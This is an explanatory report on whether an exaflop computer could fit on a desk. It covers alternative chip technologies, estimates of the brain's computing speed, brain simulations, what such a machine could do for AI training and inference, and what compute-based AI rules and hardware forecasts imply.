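|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible (superconducting, near-reversible) | 6 × 10^-19 joules per multiplication, before cooling | 0.3–6, arithmetic only | 51–66, if 4-bit |
| Optical | 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 80 watts | 1,200 | 450–575 |
| In-memory | 9.76 trillion 8-bit operations per joule | 102 | 103–131 |
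| Brain-inspired | 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second on 2.6 kilowatts | 130 | 103–131 |

**Reversible computing** avoids erasing bits and recovers energy that ordinary circuits waste. In silicon, this means charging each wire gradually and returning the charge to the power supply. Taking twice as long roughly halves the loss, but the machine then needs twice as many circuits to keep the same speed. To run an FP4 exaflop from a wall outlet, the Rubin site's power would have to fall 48-fold. If the method worked perfectly, that would take about 1,400 Rubin-sized processors instead of 29, at a cost of around $140 million at late-2025 prices. Leakage would add to the power use. Reversible silicon needs no refrigerator, so it could in principle work on a desk, but only if chips became extremely cheap.

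The result in the table comes from a superconducting circuit that changes its junctions' state gradually instead of abruptly. Johnson reports that researchers at Yokohama National University ran a multiplier of this kind at 1 GHz in 2025. The circuit uses so little energy that the total energy use depends almost entirely on the refrigerator. The range in the table runs from imec's figure of 500 watts of refrigerator power per watt of heat removed to 10,000 for a small refrigerator.

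Size is the main obstacle. The multiplier has 1,624 junctions on a chip of 4 square millimetres, so the billion multipliers needed for 10^18 multiplications per second would cover 4,000 square metres. At 100 million junctions per square centimetre, they would cover 1.6 square metres. In IEEE Spectrum's *New superconductor microprocessor yields a substantial boost in efficiency* (2021), Christopher Ayala estimates that a processor built this way would be about 80 times as efficient, after accounting for cooling. According to the article, such processors are better suited to data centres and supercomputers.

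**Optical computing** represents numbers by the brightness or phase of light. Dimming a beam multiplies its brightness by a fraction, and a detector that collects several beams adds them up. These steps use very little energy, but converting numbers into light and back uses a lot, and optical components are much larger than transistors. Lightmatter, an American company, reported the result in the table in 2025. Its processor ran standard neural networks accurately but used about twice as much energy per operation as Rubin. Light is more useful for carrying data between chips, which mainly helps data centres.

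**In-memory computing** does arithmetic where the data is stored, so the chip never has to fetch a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A grid of memory cells holds the weights as electrical conductances. Applying a voltage to a cell produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents add up where the wires meet.

IBM published the result in the table in 2023, for a chip made with an older manufacturing process than Rubin's. The chip holds only about 4 million weights, so a language model with 70 billion would need nearly 17,000 chips. The cells are also noisy, their values drift, and converting the currents back into digital numbers uses much of the energy saved. Of the four approaches, this one seems the best suited to a desk, because it works at room temperature and avoids most memory traffic. Its power use would still have to fall by a factor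 of about 70 for an exaflop machine to run from a wall outlet.

**Brain-inspired chips** have many small processors with memory beside them, which exchange short signals only when needed. This saves energy when most of the network is inactive. The largest example is Intel's Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and is about the size of a microwave oven. It is described in Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, and the table lists Intel's ratings for it. Hala Point is no more efficient than Rubin on dense arithmetic.

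Sandia National Laboratories' *Brain-based computing for ND solutions* reports that another system at Sandia uses chips 18 times as efficient as graphics processors, but such comparisons depend heavily on the task. Most current AI models use dense arithmetic, so programmers would have to redesign them to benefit from these chips. Small brain-inspired machines already suit a desk or a robot, though they run at a fraction of an exaflop.

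Great Sky's version needs a data centre or laboratory. It uses superconducting neurons that send one another pulses of light. In October 2026, Brookhaven National Laboratory and its partners reported that one of the company's chips had kept up with recorded fusion data arriving at a million samples per second (ExecutiveGov, *Brookhaven-Led Team Tests Superconducting AI Chip*, 2026). They plan to demonstrate a network ten times as large in early 2027. Great Sky's *AI from First Principles* sets a long-term goal of a system that processes text, audio and video a million times faster than human perception on the power of one data-centre rack.

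## How does an exaFLOP compare with a human brain?

An exaFLOP machine probably does far more arithmetic than matching a human brain's abilities requires. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, found it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second would be enough, and more likely than not that 10^15 would be. At 10^15 per brain, an exaFLOP machine could do the arithmetic for a thousand brains. The popular claim that the brain is an exaFLOP machine running on 20 watts comes from rough calculations, some of which contain errors. An exaFLOP is closer to what it takes to simulate the brain's cells, which is a different task and usually takes much more computation.

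### The 20-watt exaflop

Advait Madhavan, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), claimed in NIST's 2023 article *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices* that the brain performs the equivalent of an exaflop. He compared the brain's 20 watts with Frontier's 20 megawatts and concluded that the supercomputer needs a million times as much power. IFLScience later repeated the exaflop figure to argue that the brain is far more powerful than any AI. When a reader asked how the exaflop had been measured, Madhavan pointed to a survey of published estimates. He said they ranged from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOPS, with an exaflop at the top, and called them back-of-the-envelope calculations.

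The survey is an appendix to a 2008 brain-simulation roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its estimates actually run from 10^12 to 10^28. One estimate, 1.2 × 10^18, divides each of 10^11 neurons into 10^4 compartments and allows 1,200 operations per second for each. But elsewhere the roadmap gives 1,200 as the number of operations needed to simulate one millisecond, so the result should be a thousand times higher. The roadmap's main text also gives 10^18 for a network of simple neurons, but its inputs (10^15 connections, 10 operations per step and 1,000 steps per second) multiply to 10^19, as Carlsmith noticed.

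The brain's advantage in energy efficiency depends on the estimate of its computing speed and the number format used in the comparison. The table divides four such estimates by the brain's 20 watts and compares the results with NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin site in FP8 and with JUPITER, the most efficient exascale machine according to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*.

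| Brain's speed | Operations per joule | Compared with Rubin in FP8 | Compared with JUPITER in FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.5 trillion | 14 times less efficient | 8 times more efficient |
| 10^15 | 50 trillion | 7 times more | 790 times more |
| 10^17 | 5,000 trillion | 700 times more | 79,000 times more |
| 10^18 | 50,000 trillion | 7,000 times more | 790,000 times more |

Only the last row comes near a factor of a million, and only in FP64, which a brain almost certainly doesn't need. According to Electronics Cooling, IBM's Bruno Michel told the BBC in 2013 that the brain was 10,000 times as dense and efficient as any computer, which is a much weaker claim. If he meant operations per joule, and the computer was as efficient as Titan, the fastest American machine at the time, the brain would do about 6 × 10^14 operations per second.

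### Rebuilding the number

The usual method multiplies the number of connections in the brain by how often each one carries a signal and by how much arithmetic each signal takes. A neuron collects signals from other neurons, and when its voltage passes a threshold, it sends a pulse, or spike, to other neurons through connections called synapses. Each synapse has a weight, which determines how much the spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage.

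Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. The first two columns of numbers below are his, and the last column shows one way to reach an exaflop.

| | Low | High | For an exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Operations per second | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10^18 |

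Older estimates were most wrong about the spike rate. Many assumed about 100 spikes per second, which some neurons can reach in bursts. But according to one study that Carlsmith cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. If that is roughly right, the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain the 10 spikes per second in the last column.

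The low value for operations per spike assumes that a synapse only adds its weight to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. The high value allows for more complicated behaviour. For example, one researcher counts 40 operations for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds.

These operations don't have to be precise. Experiments and models suggest that a synapse stores between a fraction of a bit and about 5 bits, and that a neuron's voltage carries 6 or 7 bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, which makes FP8 a fairer basis for comparison than FP64.

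A brain simulation must also compute when each neuron fires. Simple models of firing take 5 to 13 operations per millisecond per neuron, or about 10^15 per second for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 10^17 per second for the same number. Both estimates fit within Carlsmith's range. Some recent artificial neural networks that predict the behaviour of a single neuron need 10^7 to 10^10 operations per second, which would put the whole brain at 10^18 to 10^21. Carlsmith gives the retinal examples little weight. If a large network predicts a neuron well, its size is sufficient, but a smaller network might do just as well.

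### Moravec, Kurzweil and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, avoided counting synapses. He started from the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing, because engineers had written programs that did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the steps:

- The retina's output nerve has a million fibres, each of which reports edges or motion in one patch of the image.
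- It processes about ten images per second, for 10 million detections.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, or 10^9 per second for the whole retina.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second.

The last step is the weakest. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Both methods assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation as the retina, per neuron or per unit of volume, and nobody knows whether it does.

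In 1999 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he used about 10^16. Replacing the 200 with Carlsmith's spike rates lowers the 1999 estimate to between 10^13 and 10^14, so most of Kurzweil's disagreement with Moravec comes from the rate he assumed for each connection.

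These methods agree better than their different starting points would suggest, but that isn't strong confirmation, because most estimates based on synapses share the same assumption about what a synapse does. An error in that assumption would make all of those estimates wrong.

### Why simulation costs more

A machine can match what a brain does without copying how the brain does it, so it might need far less computation than a copy would. Carlsmith compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. An engineer can calculate how many bricks would be enough to do the job of the steel, but a better design might need far fewer.

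Simulation gives up this freedom. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors. A computer can do the same multiplication in one operation, but simulating every transistor takes at least 300, and many times that if the program follows the voltages in small time steps. Simulating a brain has the same problem on a much larger scale, and Sandberg and Bostrom show how the cost grows with detail:

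| What the simulation tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 |

Time steps account for much of the difference between the computing power needed to simulate the brain's spikes and that needed to match its abilities. A program that updates 10^15 synapses every millisecond makes 10^18 updates per second, which requires an exaflop even at one operation per update. But if each synapse receives at most one spike per second, at least 99.9% of those updates do nothing useful. Programs can skip idle synapses, but they then have to track when and where each spike is due.

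In an informal poll at a workshop on brain simulation, most participants expected that a faithful copy would need a level of detail somewhere between spikes and small molecules, or 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second. By Landauer's bound, a brain using 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, which suggests that the upper part of that range reflects the work of simulating chemistry on a computer more than anything the brain computes. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 operations per second.

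The other problem with simulation is knowing what to simulate, and more speed wouldn't solve it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating all 302 would take less than a billion operations per second even with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which a phone can easily do. But as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

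### What supercomputers have simulated

In 2009, researchers at IBM and Berkeley Lab simulated a network with 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009) reports that a network the size of the human cortex would need more than an exaflop to run in real time.

The projection is easy to reconstruct. Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues (2009), in *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, give the human cortex 200 trillion synapses, 20 times as many as in their network. Their computer, Dawn, peaked at about half a petaflop and ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. Multiplying the three gives 1 to 10 exaflops. The same calculation for two later simulations gives very different answers:

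| Year and machine | Network | Slower than real time | Speed needed for a human-sized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Dawn | 10 trillion synapses | 100–1,000 times | 1–10 exaflops |
| 2012, Sequoia | 137 trillion synapses | 1,542 times | about 45 exaflops |
| 2013, K computer | about 1% of the brain's network | 2,400 times | about 2,400 exaflops |

These figures mostly reflect how well each program used its computer, and they can't all be measurements of the brain. Much of the programs' work was storing connections and delivering spikes. Dawn's simulations filled nearly all of its 144 terabytes of memory. The K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second, according to Gizmodo, and used about a petabyte of memory, according to Medical Design Briefs. It could do 10 petaflops, the same speed Kurzweil had given for a whole brain.

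The K computer's software sent every spike to every processor, and each processor had to check whether it needed the spike. According to R&D World, this took one bit of memory per neuron on each processor. That is 125 megabytes per processor for a billion neurons, but it would be 12.5 gigabytes for 100 billion, not counting the memory for synapses. Programmers have since found ways to send spikes only to the processors that need them.

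The size of a simulation is also a poor guide to its realism. In *10^14*, Wong, Preissl and colleagues (2012) ran the Sequoia simulation to test a design for IBM's brain-inspired chips, and stressed that it was not a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. By contrast, Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a simulation on Japan's Fugaku, a machine of nearly half an exaflop. This simulation includes the structure of individual neurons but has only about 10 million of them, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as a human brain.

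Exascale machines have now run networks of human size. In January 2026, Futurism reported that Markus Diesmann's team at Jülich had shown that JUPITER could run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as in the human cortex. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex objected that running a simulation as large as a brain is not the same as simulating the brain. Much of the work went into software. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) explains that no earlier simulation program for graphics processors could use a whole supercomputer and still meet neuroscientists' needs. *CerebroSim* (September 2026) presents a whole-brain simulator that handles 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, the fastest listed machine.

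That is still fewer synapses than Sequoia simulated in 2012 with a fiftieth of an exaFLOP. The 2009 projection that an exaFLOP machine could hold such a network was about right. But no simulation has yet shown human-like abilities, and a faster computer wouldn't add the biology that the simulations leave out.

### Whether operations are the right measure

A brain may be limited more by moving signals around than by arithmetic, in which case operations per second are the wrong measure. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, points out that the fibres connecting neurons make up a substantial share of the brain's mass, which evolution would probably have used for something else if communication took few resources. The group therefore prefers traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of connections in a network that a computer can follow each second.

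Whether the Sequoia supercomputer outperforms the brain depends on the measure. Sequoia's peak of about 20 petaflops is 20 times Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. But AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* estimates that the brain is between 1 and 30 times as powerful as Sequoia in traversed edges per second (TEPS).

Current AI chips are also limited more by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic when simulating a brain. If each synapse's weight takes one byte and the computer fetches it from memory whenever a spike arrives, Carlsmith's figures imply reading 10 to 1,000 terabytes per second. A Rubin processor does 17.5 petaflops in FP8, more than 17 times his estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, but it reads only about 20 terabytes per second from memory. That is about twice the low end of the range, and the high end would take 50 processors. AI companies get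 around this limit by using each weight for many users' requests at once, which doesn't help a machine that runs a single brain.

Carlsmith replies that even if the brain does nothing resembling a floating-point operation, a computer that replaces it has to do some number of them, and it is useful to know how many would be enough. He assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs. His defence of the estimate is fair, but because of this assumption, the estimate alone can't show whether any particular machine could match a brain.

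A deeper objection is that counting spikes leaves out the chemistry inside neurons. One philosopher counted proteins as processors and estimated more than 10^20 operations per second. Carlsmith answers that a neuron's chemistry can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore the chemistry. How hard it is to get them right is uncertain. In one review he cites, simple models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in one common type of neuron, but the experiments bypassed the neuron's branches, where some of the complexity may lie.

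### The $1,000 brain

Moravec and Kurzweil both used their estimates to predict when ordinary people could afford hardware as fast as a brain. In 1988, Moravec forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would match it by 2030 (quoted in a comment on Yudkowsky, 2021, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*). Ten years later he raised the requirement to 10^14 but kept the date at about 2030, because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he expected. The abstract of Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the date as "in the 2020s". In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second in about 2023. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* lowered the requirement to 10^16 and moved the date to about 2020.

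The supercomputer part of Moravec's first forecast came true early. Moravec reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second.

For the $1,000 machine, the table uses Epoch AI's price for AI chips at the end of 2025 and the ratios between formats in NVIDIA's GB200 generation:

| Format | Speed for $1,000 | Moravec's 10^14 | Kurzweil's 10^16 |
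|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 350 teraflops | 3.5 times as fast | 29 times too slow |
| FP8 | 175 teraflops | 1.8 times as fast | 57 times too slow |
| FP16 | 88 teraflops | slightly too slow | 114 times too slow |
| FP64 | 1.4 teraflops | 71 times too slow | 7,100 times too slow |

In FP8, Moravec was right and even a few years early, at least for the chips alone, since a complete computer costs more. Kurzweil was too optimistic in every format. At the two rates of price improvement that Epoch AI reports, $1,000 will buy 10^16 FP8 operations per second between 2036 and 2040, 16 to 20 years late. Moravec and Kurzweil extrapolated in similar ways, so much of Moravec's success comes from setting a target a hundred times lower.

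Moravec's forecast was less accurate for memory. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, he estimated that a brain stores 8 × 10^14 bits, or 100 terabytes. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, which costs several thousand dollars, has 128 gigabytes, about 780 times less. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the memory a dollar buys had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years. At that pace, a machine for the same price would have 100 terabytes in about 2040.

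Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a $1 million machine would reach different speeds, using a fast and a slow trend in the price of computing. They expected 10^15 operations per second in 2008 on the fast trend or 2023 on the slow one, and the 10^18 needed for spiking neurons in 2019 or 2042. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought chips with 1.4 petaflops in FP64 and 350 petaflops in FP4. That meets the lower target in every format but falls short of an exaflop by a factor of 3 in FP4 and about 700 in FP64. The fast trend was clearly too optimistic, while the slow trend's date of 2042 looks cautious for FP4 and perhaps too early for FP64.

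## What could an exaFLOP machine on a desk do for AI?

An exaFLOP machine on a desk would be far too slow to train a frontier AI model, but it could run roughly a thousand copies of a large model. Memory would limit the number of copies, and more than 90% of the machine's arithmetic capacity would go unused. Ordinary hardware can also increasingly do much of what people might want from such a machine. In 2025, the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card were only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

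### Training

At 40% of its peak speed, an exaFLOP machine does 4 × 10^17 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or eight years. The table does the same calculation for four models, using training estimates from Epoch AI:

| Model | Released | Training computation | Time on one exaFLOP machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.5 months |
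| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 5 years |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 40 years |

Epoch AI marks the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. In mid-2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of, though frontier runs had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would take the desk machine 200 years. Not every company has kept up with fivefold annual growth. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, about 15 times what Epoch AI estimates it used.

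These times also assume that the whole run uses the format in which the machine reaches an exaflop. For a desktop machine, that will most likely be FP4. If the machine slows down in FP16 as much as NVIDIA's Rubin does, an eight-year run would take about 70 years.

Starting an eight-year run wouldn't make sense anyway, because training methods improve too quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, an owner who waited 18 months and then used the newer methods could match the eight-year result in six or seven months of training, finishing about six years earlier. Epoch AI uses this kind of reasoning to estimate the longest training run worth doing. The sixfold rate can't last, though, because by 2038, the earliest date calculated above for an FP4 exaFLOP machine on a desk, it would shorten the eight-year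 run to a tenth of a second.

The machine would be much more useful for small jobs. A run of 10^23 FLOP, far below the frontier, would take about three days.

### Running a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the model uses. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, and an exaFLOP machine could process at most 10^18 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 5 million tokens per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes users want at least 35 tokens per second. At that speed, the machine could do the arithmetic for up to about 143,000 copies of the model.

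Memory bandwidth makes this number far lower. To write one token, the machine has to read all the active parameters from memory, and 100 billion parameters in FP4 take up 50 gigabytes. A desk machine with the 12.5 terabytes per second estimated earlier can read them 250 times per second, so a single user gets 250 tokens per second while the arithmetic units are almost idle.

Batching helps because the machine can read each parameter once and use it for many conversations. But each conversation has its own KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for every new token. The machine has to read this cache for every token too, and can't share it between conversations. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, the KV cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes about 0.28 gigabytes.

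In each step, the machine writes one token for every conversation. The step takes (50 + 0.28 × number of conversations) ÷ 12,500 seconds, where the top line is in gigabytes:

| Conversations at once | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 gigabytes | 250 | 250 |
| 10 | 53 | 240 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 78 | 160 | 16,000 |
| 1,000 | 330 | 38 | 38,000 |
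| 2,500 | 750 | 17 | 42,000 |

Running a hundred conversations at once slows each one by only about a third. Beyond that, the KV caches make up most of the data, and adding conversations mainly slows everyone down. The total can't exceed 45,000 tokens per second at any batch size, which is less than 1% of the arithmetic limit. At 35 tokens per second each, the machine can run about 1,100 copies. The batch in the last row would also fill 748 gigabytes of memory, as much as the DGX Station has in total.

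Longer conversations reduce the number of copies further. Epoch AI uses 128,000 tokens to represent long sessions with AI agents. At that length, each KV cache takes about 4.5 gigabytes, and the machine can run only about 70 copies.

Sparse models such as Kimi K2.6 use only some of their parameters for each token. But different conversations use different parameters, so the machine has to read nearly all of them for a large batch. For a trillion parameters in FP4, that is 500 gigabytes per step, which limits each user to 25 tokens per second.

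Real hardware also falls short of its rated bandwidth. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak bandwidth, partly because they spent time exchanging data. At 30%, the desk machine could run only about 200 copies at 8,000 tokens each. Speculative decoding would make up most of the loss by roughly tripling the output speed. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single step.

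Data-centre chips have much more memory bandwidth relative to their computing speed. Based on figures in SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, 111 NVIDIA B200 processors provide a dense FP4 exaflop and can read 889 terabytes per second from memory. By the calculation above, that would allow up to 3.2 million tokens per second. But reading memory that fast would take about 36 kilowatts, as much as 24 wall outlets can supply.

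Reading a prompt demands much less of memory than writing an answer, because the machine can process all the prompt's tokens together. It reads the parameters once for thousands of tokens, which brings it much closer to its arithmetic limit. It could read a 100,000-word novel in well under a second, but would need about nine minutes to write one for a single user. Even if each of the 1,100 copies read eight tokens for every one it wrote, they would use only about 7% of the machine's arithmetic capacity. A machine with the same memory and a tenth of the arithmetic speed would do this job just as well.

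Operations per second are therefore a poor measure of how much AI a machine can run. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### How quickly frontier abilities reach a desk

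In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best that fit on one gaming graphics card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The smaller models were behind by 6.3 months on a combined index of AI ability, about 7.4 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on one of the two tests, GPQA-Diamond, in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

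Epoch AI decided which models fit on a card by adding up the memory for 4-bit parameters, a KV cache for 8,000 tokens and about 2 gigabytes of overhead. The RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes are enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI then drew a trend line through the best scores in each group and measured the average gap between the lines.

The true lag is probably somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, although small models were also catching up there. The 8,000-token limit is another weakness, since reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for a single answer. A KV cache of that length would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. On the other hand, the study counted only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, and owners who accept slower answers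 can keep part of a larger model elsewhere.

Epoch AI's May 2026 update covers open-weight models of every size, which anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models. The gap was about three months in an October 2025 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Many open-weight models are too large for a gaming card. At 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need the memory of 16 such cards.

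A model a few months behind the frontier can run on a DGX Station, which has 1.5% of an exaflop in dense FP4. NVIDIA rates the machine for models of up to a trillion parameters, according to Techzine, though the rating doesn't cover how fast they will run. The much smaller DGX Spark was designed for models of 200 billion parameters.

One practitioner expects gaming cards to take longer to catch up. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model running on an RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a large open model, in late 2027, about 18 months after the talk. If GLM-5.2 was itself about four months behind the frontier, models on the card would be nearly two years behind the frontier, though Osman called his estimate conservative.

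### The brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that one gaming graphics card could probably run a human-level AI, and even train it from scratch. This AI would use a "brain-like" learning algorithm that he expects someone to discover. He thinks language models will fall short, and that the new algorithm will be much more capable while using far less computation. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, which he considers a fairly uniform learning system that starts out almost blank. He thinks the cortex's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit in the genome.

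In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's range for the brain and adjusts it downwards. He considers 10^14 operations per second a very cautious upper limit. He also argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most 100 billion bits of learned information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, 8,000 times less than Moravec's estimate, and would fit in the memory of a gaming graphics card.

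If Byrnes is right, a desk exaFLOP machine has at least 10,000 times the arithmetic that one such AI needs. It couldn't run 10,000 of them, though, because its 748 gigabytes of memory would hold only about 60. Batching helps with language models because the copies share one set of parameters. It might not help here, because Byrnes expects brain-like AIs to keep learning as they work, so each copy would soon have its own parameters. Even at the low end of Carlsmith's range, each AI would need about 10 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so the machine's memory would be fast enough for only one.

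Byrnes expects training to need a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Running at 40% of peak, a desk exaFLOP machine could do this in 14 hours, while ten of NVIDIA's H100 processors would take about two months in FP16. Byrnes expects researchers to use about as much hardware as those ten H100s but to finish in a couple of weeks.

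He also thinks that once brain-like AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take at most about 30 more person-years of research. A small group could therefore do it within two years, with little warning. He guesses that brain-like AI is 5 to 25 years away.

The commenter who replied to his post in most detail accepts that a gaming card may eventually be enough but disputes that it will come first. Early versions of an algorithm are usually inefficient. If the first useful version needs 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, only a large data centre can train it. Another commenter estimates the lifetime figure at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A desk exaFLOP machine would take nine days to do that much computation and 24 years to do 1,000 times as much. The first commenter therefore expects someone with a large cluster to automate much of AI research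 more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

Byrnes answers that researchers will make the algorithm efficient while it is still a toy that few people have noticed. This is possible, but they would have to optimise the method before anyone knows whether it works at scale. The reply seems more convincing on this point, since companies with large data centres would have good reason to try a promising but inefficient algorithm early.

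Other commenters question whether there is a single missing insight. One argues that evolution works in small steps, so the brain probably combines many innovations that were each useful on their own. Researchers might then need years to find them all, and the AI would improve gradually. Another replies that the order of discovery matters, because someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece.

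Byrnes's view of language models is also open to doubt. He expected them to remain mundane research aids, and they have become much more than that, though they may still have important limits. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on its own staff's work and found that none met the standard it sets for employees.

### Rules that rely on data centres

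Some AI rules apply only above a certain amount of training computation. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10^25 FLOP, which a desk exaFLOP machine would reach in about nine and a half months. Regulators can find a large data centre by its power use, but a desk machine would be hard to find this way because it would use no more electricity than a domestic heater.

A group of such machines would be almost as hard to notice. In three months, about 160 of them could do as much computation as Grok 4's training required, if their owner could connect them well enough. They would draw 240 kilowatts, whereas NVIDIA's Rubin processors would need about 11 megawatts to provide the same computing power.

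Even today, regulators can't easily tell which models are above the threshold. Epoch AI sometimes has to estimate a model's training computation from its test scores, because developers publish too little. A lower threshold would catch smaller runs but cover many more models. Epoch AI cautions that the number of models above 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times as high as it projects.

Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a brain-like superintelligence once the method is known, so monitoring data centres would help only a little. If his critics are right, the first dangerous systems will need large data centres, and governments that monitor those centres could have a year or more to act before desktop machines have the same abilities. Rules that depend on visible data centres could work during that time, but not for long afterwards.

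## Do hardware trends tell us when machine intelligence arrives?

Hardware trends can suggest the decades in which machine intelligence might arrive, but not the date. More computation has made AI more capable, and a few people who extrapolated computer speeds before 2010 named dates that now look close. But recent estimates attribute about half of the yearly growth in what a training run can achieve to better algorithms, most of the rest to using more chips for longer, and about a tenth to faster chips. In 2026, the rate at which OpenAI's models improved at predicting text rose about sevenfold, and better chips explain little of that increase.

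### Dating AI by hardware alone

The simplest forecasts put the arrival of AI in the year when computers match the brain's speed. In an imaginary debate with Hans Moravec, Yudkowsky presents Moravec's 1988 forecast this way. Moravec's estimate that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second, combined with a chart of computer speeds, pointed to strong AI in about 2010. Supercomputers that fast existed by then, but strong AI did not. An online debater later made a similar argument from Intel's and DARPA's promises of much faster chips.

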